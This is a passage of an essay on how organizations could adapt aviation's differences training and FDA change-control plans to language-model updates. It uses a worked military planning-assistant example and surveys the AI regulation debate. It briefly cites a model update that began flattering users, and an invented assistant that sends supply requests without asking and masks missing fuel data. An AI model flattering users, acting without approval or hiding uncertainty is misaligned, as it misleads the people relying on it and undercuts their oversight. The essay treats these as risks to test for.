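Saved instructions also need checking when the model changes. ChatGPT Mil lets staff build custom versions for repeated jobs, such as filling in travel forms or answering contracting opportunities, and Grok has reusable "playbooks". Whoever wrote the instructions may have tested them thoroughly on one model, while dozens of colleagues use them without knowing which model that was. If the new model handles the instructions differently, any new errors will affect all of those colleagues at once.

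Having several products could help. Lopez suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion", and an officer who puts the same question to all three may spot a new error in one of the models. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, because models can share a mistake. Many people are also unlikely to consult all three for a routine task such as filling in a travel form.

When GPT-5.6 replaces GPT-5.4 for a logistics officer, the official documents do not assign anyone to compare the two models on the officer's kind of work beforehand, or to tell the officer about the change.

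### When the Pentagon ordered Claude out

People have more to relearn when they switch suppliers than when the same company updates its product, as the Asiana captain did after moving from Airbus to Boeing. The Pentagon forced such a switch in early 2026. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being allowed any lawful use. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove its products from all national security systems.

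People who used only GenAI.mil had nothing to unlearn because Claude was never available there, but the order affected people who already had it on other systems. Those users would have had to learn which of their prompts still worked with a replacement, which requests it refused and how it expressed doubt. They would also have had to stop relying on their sense of which answers were safe to accept, which is harder because nobody writes it down. DefenseScoop covers the dispute but not how these users adapted, so this account of what they would have had to relearn is inferred from how the products differ.

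An order to remove a model also leaves less time to prepare. A department that plans to switch suppliers can run both models side by side for a few weeks and let people compare them on their own work, which isn't possible when it has been ordered to remove one of them.

In late August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the designation and the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". If Claude returns, it may be a later version than the one its former users gave up, and they will have spent months using another company's model. They may still feel that they already know Claude.

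## A differences procedure for language-model updates and where the aviation comparison fails

An organization that receives a new version of a language model could borrow the FAA's method of comparing an old aircraft with a new one. The accidents and updates already described show what such a method must guard against. The last two columns of this table are judgments based on the evidence, and no investigator presented them in this form.

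| Case | What changed | Information users received | Error | Who gained from less training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kegworth, 1989 | A vibration gauge had become reliable | A bulletin that drew attention to the gauge only implicitly | Too little trust | Nobody obvious, since the captain took the full 737 course |
| Asiana 214, 2013 | The captain moved to an autothrottle that could stop controlling speed | A demonstration of the low-speed protection, without its exception | Too much trust | Nobody obvious, since the course took about two months |
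| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Boeing added MCAS | None | Neither, since the crew did not know MCAS existed | Boeing, and airlines that avoided simulator sessions |
| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | Boeing added MCAS | A bulletin about the fault, with no practice | Unclear | Boeing, and airlines that avoided simulator sessions |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model began to flatter users | A note about improvements and "subtle changes" | Too much trust | Nobody, since there was no training to shorten |

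Only the MAX cases involve a clear financial motive. Asiana's instructors had nothing to gain from leaving out the exception, and some of them did not know about it. An independent reviewer can help when a manufacturer wants a short course, but someone also has to look for differences that nobody has thought to mention.

The method also has to cover improvements, which the Kegworth captain needed to hear about, and provide practice, which the Ethiopian crew lacked.

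### An invented example: the planning assistant

The procedure below is an original proposal that adapts the FAA's steps to language models. Nobody has tested it. The headquarters, the assistant and all the numbers about them are invented.

At a military headquarters, 200 staff use an AI assistant to plan the movement of vehicles and supplies. They have worked with version 1 for eight months, and the supplier now offers version 2.

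The headquarters first names version 1 as the base and version 2 as the candidate. Each name has to cover the whole product, including the standing instructions, the search tool and settings such as how long the model works on a question. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally shortened that time for one setting, and comparing only the model names would have missed the change.

The comparison should start from the version staff actually know. Staff who were away during the last update may need a separate comparison. The headquarters should also compare the versions in reverse, in case it has to return to version 1.

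Next, it runs both versions on 600 past tasks with agreed answers, using the prompts its staff normally use.

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 486 | 24 |
| Version 1 wrong | 60 | 30 |

Version 2 gets 546 tasks right (91 percent), up from 510 (85 percent) for version 1, but the update also introduces 24 negative flips. Version 2 therefore keeps 486 of version 1's 510 correct answers, which gives a compatibility score of 0.95.

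The headquarters then looks for patterns. Fifteen of the 24 new errors are fuel estimates made with some data missing. The other nine have nothing obvious in common, so no course can teach people where to expect them. Forty of the 60 improvements are routes that cross bridges with weight limits.

Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" if it causes no new errors in the cases where a particular user trusts the model. The headquarters can roughly test for this by asking staff which answers they normally accept without checking. If staff recalculate every fuel estimate anyway, those 15 errors will do little harm.

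### Five differences and four levels of training

Office workers do not need the FAA's five levels, which depend partly on types of cockpit simulator. Four are enough here:

- *Notice*: a short message, with no check that anyone has read it.
- *Lesson*: a demonstration of old and new answers side by side, followed by a few questions.
- *Exercise*: practice on prepared cases, with feedback after each one.
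- *Supervised practice*: real work that a colleague trained on the new version reviews before it goes out.

A notice is enough only if no harm follows when a user never reads it. This is stricter than the FAA's rule, which allows the lowest level of differences training on any of several grounds, of which harmlessness is only one.

| Difference in version 2 | What happens if a user never learns of it | Minimum training |
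|---|---|---|
| Answers begin with a summary | She sees the new layout at once | Notice |
| The assistant refuses to estimate casualties | She sees the refusal and asks a colleague | Notice |
| Routes over bridges with weight limits are now reliable | She keeps working them out by hand | Lesson |
| When fuel data are missing, the assistant inserts a typical figure instead of giving a warning | She accepts a wrong estimate | Exercise |
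| The assistant can send supply requests without asking | A draft goes out as a real order | Supervised practice |

The FAA makes similar distinctions in its sample tables. If the guidance bars on a pilot's display start at 12 degrees instead of 8, reading about the change is enough. If pilots have to tune the radio through a new unit, they practice on a training device.

A notice could be enough for the bridge routes, since a user who misses it only wastes time. But a user who always redoes these routes by hand will not see that the assistant now gets them right, and a notice that only calls them reliable gives her little reason to stop. A lesson can show her several routes that version 1 got wrong and version 2 gets right.

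Staff need practice with the fuel estimates because they have learned to look for a warning that no longer appears. Most of the estimates in the exercise should be correct. If half of them were wrong, staff might learn to distrust version 2 in general. The FAA has a comparable rule for simplified training devices, which must not teach pilots habits that would be wrong in the real aircraft.

Automatic supply requests resemble MCAS most closely, because the software acts without a direct command and staff may not know it can. Staff need to practice finding the approval setting, recognizing a request that has already gone out, and canceling it.

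As in the FAA's master table, the highest training level among the differences sets the overall requirement. Nobody may use version 2 alone until they have completed supervised practice, though the other differences can be taught at their own levels. If the headquarters turns off automatic sending, the highest remaining level is an exercise.

This gives managers a useful incentive to remove risky functions, since doing so saves training time. But they could save the same time by leaving a function off the list, so the person who compiles the list should not also be responsible for meeting the release date.

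### Testing people who know version 1

The headquarters now needs to test whether the training works. It sets the passing result before the test, as the FAA expects manufacturers to do. The training passes if staff accept no more than 5 of the 48 faulty fuel estimates they see.

Twelve experienced users try version 2 without training, as pilots do in the FAA's T1 test. Each completes 40 ordinary tasks, four of which contain a fuel estimate with the new error. Together they accept 31 of the 48 errors.

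Another 12 users complete the lesson and the exercise before they take the test, and they accept nine errors. The course helped a great deal, but the result still fails the standard.

The headquarters can improve the course and try it on a different group. It can also change the software, for example by adding a standing instruction for the assistant to list any missing fuel data. That instruction is a model update and could affect other answers, so the headquarters has to repeat the comparison on the 600 tasks before it tests users again.

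The test should also count how often people redo the bridge routes by hand. Otherwise a course that made staff suspicious of every answer could pass, even though it would waste much of the update's benefit.

Once the results are good enough, 20 people use version 2 for two weeks while the others stay on version 1. Headquarters records the corrections the 20 users make and expands the release if it finds no serious surprises. The FAA similarly revises its training minimums when experience in service shows a need.

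### How much 300 successful trials can prove

Suppose the headquarters keeps automatic sending but sets the assistant to ask for approval first. The assistant asks in all 300 tests, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5 percent of the time:

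(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The headquarters can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

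If the staff prepare 1,000 supply requests a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean ten unapproved orders sent daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The first row shows the limit for a trouble-free test with eight randomly chosen pilots, the number who evaluated the 737-10.

The trials also have to include the conditions that cause the failure. Suppose one task in 50 has missing fuel data. A random sample of 300 tasks will contain about six of these, and if all six succeed, the failure rate for such tasks could still be as high as 39 percent. The headquarters should therefore deliberately test many tasks with missing data. Repeating the FAA's 2019 MAX tests hundreds of times would not have revealed how crews handled a false angle-of-attack reading, because none of the listed scenarios included one.

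The formula also assumes independent trials. Three hundred copies of one request with different dates are closer to a single trial, because the model may handle them all the same way.

### How US rules treat updates to medical AI

The United States already has a system for approving updates to AI in medical devices. Manufacturers normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, they can get advance permission for planned changes.

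FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a manufacturer submit a plan describing the intended changes, how it will test and release them, and their benefits and risks. The plan should contain a small number of specific changes that tests can verify. The current version of the guidance (FDA, 2025) keeps these three parts. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), it also covers when a change still needs a new application.

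In one of the FDA's examples, software sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while detecting nearly as many real emergencies as before, or more. If the new version passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it, update the labeling and inform users without asking the FDA again.

But suppose the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer did not include this ability in its plan, so it needs a new submission before adding prediction to the device's approved uses. By the same reasoning, the planning assistant's ability to send supply requests would need a separate review, even if the only other change were that its answers had become more accurate.

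The FDA also recommends that manufacturers assess all the changes together and compare each one with the device as it was before any of the changes. This makes it harder for a series of small updates to add up to a large change that nobody has reviewed. The FAA's advice on choosing a base aircraft has a similar purpose.

The FDA gives more attention than the FAA to practical problems with software updates. It suggests that manufacturers consider:

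- how users will see which version produced a result
- whether users can read about an update before installing it, or decline it
- when to return devices to an earlier version
- whether to run old patient data through the new model, and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters

These are questions for manufacturers to consider, and most of the guidance is not binding. But a manufacturer that departs from the approved plan may be selling the device illegally.

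The FAA does more than the FDA to find out whether experienced users can adapt. The FDA expects manufacturers to communicate changes and, where appropriate, train users, but it has no counterpart to the FAA's training levels or its test of pilots who know only the old aircraft. In the hospital example, nurses who have learned to ignore frequent false alarms may keep responding slowly after the alarm becomes reliable, as the Kegworth captain kept ignoring the vibration gauge. New labeling alone may not change that habit.

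Such a plan could suit the headquarters, which can decide in advance what the assistant is for, which changes to accept and how well each new version must perform. It would not suit the supplier of a general language model, because one update can affect thousands of uses that the supplier never listed.

### Incomplete lists and varying prompts

The aviation comparison is weakest where it depends on a list of differences. Someone at Boeing knew MCAS existed and could have listed it, but a language model can acquire a new behavior in training without its developer intending it or knowing about it.

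An organization can do without a complete list, though, because it only needs to know about the differences that affect its own important work. The headquarters can test fuel estimates and supply requests thoroughly and ignore changes in how the assistant writes poetry. For new errors without a pattern, such as the nine in the example, it can have a person check every important answer. This takes time but doesn't require predicting where the errors will occur.

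Rewording a request can also change the result, as it did in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Two planners who ask for the same route in different words may get different answers, whereas a pilot who moves the same control in the same conditions can usually expect the same response.

The headquarters can reduce this problem by testing the saved prompts its staff use most, along with several ordinary rewordings of each. It should also repeat some requests word for word to measure how much the answers normally vary. For the most important tasks, it can require everyone to use an approved prompt. People will still ask questions in ways that nobody tested, so success with approved prompts does not justify trusting the assistant with everything.

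### Frequent updates and unread notices

Suppliers update language models far more often than Boeing redesigns the 737, so no organization could run a full evaluation and a new training course for every update.

One solution is to pin the model, or stay on a fixed version, such as one of OpenAI's dated models, until the organization chooses to update. If the headquarters trains 200 people for two hours after each update, updating quarterly instead of monthly reduces training from 4,800 hours a year to 1,600.

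In the example, version 2 gets about 60 more tasks right out of every 1,000, so a month's delay also leaves staff with many errors that the supplier has already fixed. A few weeks of testing is easier to justify than a year on an old model. Waiting is not always possible, because suppliers retire old versions and a security fix may have to go out at once, with the comparison done afterward.

A headquarters could satisfy the Pentagon's 30-day rule by giving a test group access to version 2 in that time, without moving everyone to it. If commanders take the rule to mean that everyone should switch within 30 days, they will have to shorten the testing or limit what staff can do with the new model.

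Another problem is that people stop reading frequent notices. A weekly message about changes to an assistant would probably be less effective than Boeing's bulletin was at Ethiopian Airlines, because most of the changes would not matter to most readers.

The headquarters should send fewer notices and train people only when a change could have serious consequences. It could leave the new summary layout out of its notices, because users will see it anyway. It could put a warning about the missing fuel data beside the estimate, where a planner will see it before making a decision. A training exercise gives the headquarters evidence of what people can do, which a record of opened notices does not.

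### Suppliers that do not disclose changes

Boeing withheld information that airlines could not easily have discovered themselves. An AI supplier may also say little about an update, either to protect trade secrets or because it does not know what has changed.

Users can test a language model more easily than an airline can test an aircraft, because an airline cannot deliberately make angle-of-attack vanes fail on hundreds of passenger flights. The headquarters can run hundreds of tasks overnight and compare the answers with the previous day's. If it also records response times and refusals, it may detect changes that the supplier did not announce or intend. A daily check like this would probably have revealed OpenAI's accidental cut in thinking time within days.

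Such tests are less useful for finding a function that nobody suspects. If no test task involves a supply request, the headquarters may not discover that the assistant can send one. The headquarters' contract should therefore require the supplier to disclose any new actions the assistant can take, announce version changes in advance and keep the old version available during testing. A large government customer is more likely to get those terms than a small business.

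New laws may help a little. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. A safety framework explains how a company manages its models' most serious risks, so it is unlikely to mention a change such as a model no longer including a warning with its fuel estimates.

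Aviation also has institutions that most AI users lack. The FAA can stop an unqualified pilot from flying, and a crash leads to a public investigation. Nobody licenses the users of a planning assistant, and if a driver notices a wrong fuel estimate and fills the tank, headquarters may never hear of it. Headquarters can at least withhold version 2 from people who have not completed the exercise, and ask users to report mistakes they catch. But it will learn less from its failures than aviation does, because most of them will be too small to investigate.

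### Who wants aviation-style rules for AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed FAA-type safety regulation for AI in June 2026, according to the Japanese technology column *AIを作った者が自らへの縛りを求める Anthropic CEOの異端の提言* (クラウド Watch, 2026). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he wants governments to be able to block dangerous systems. He also called for government intervention in an ABC News interview, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026).

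Some of his competitors support parts of this approach. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans by Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. All three want independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagree about the federal government's role. In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that all three companies had asked on the same day for strict limits.

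In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, who helped pass the 2020 aircraft certification act, proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing for advanced AI (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Continuous testing would suit language models better than a single examination before release, because suppliers keep changing the models.

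In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that a new regulator is needed and prefers to apply existing laws within each industry. He sees some sense in requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. The FDA's system supports his preference because it handles updates under existing medical regulation. That system is less useful to an office that uses one general model for many kinds of work.

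Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers a body modeled on FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms with their funding and under government supervision. Such a body could bring in people who understand the technology, but it might also give companies too much influence over their own rules.

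Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, makes that objection to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the solution. The MAX supports his concern, since a Boeing employee doing certification work for the FAA agreed to a plan to use the name MCAS only inside the company. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

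Much of this debate is about whether a model is safe enough to release, which corresponds to certifying an aircraft. Differences training begins after that decision. Even if a regulator correctly approved version 2 of the planning assistant as safer than version 1, the headquarters would still have to teach its staff that version 2 no longer gives the fuel warning.
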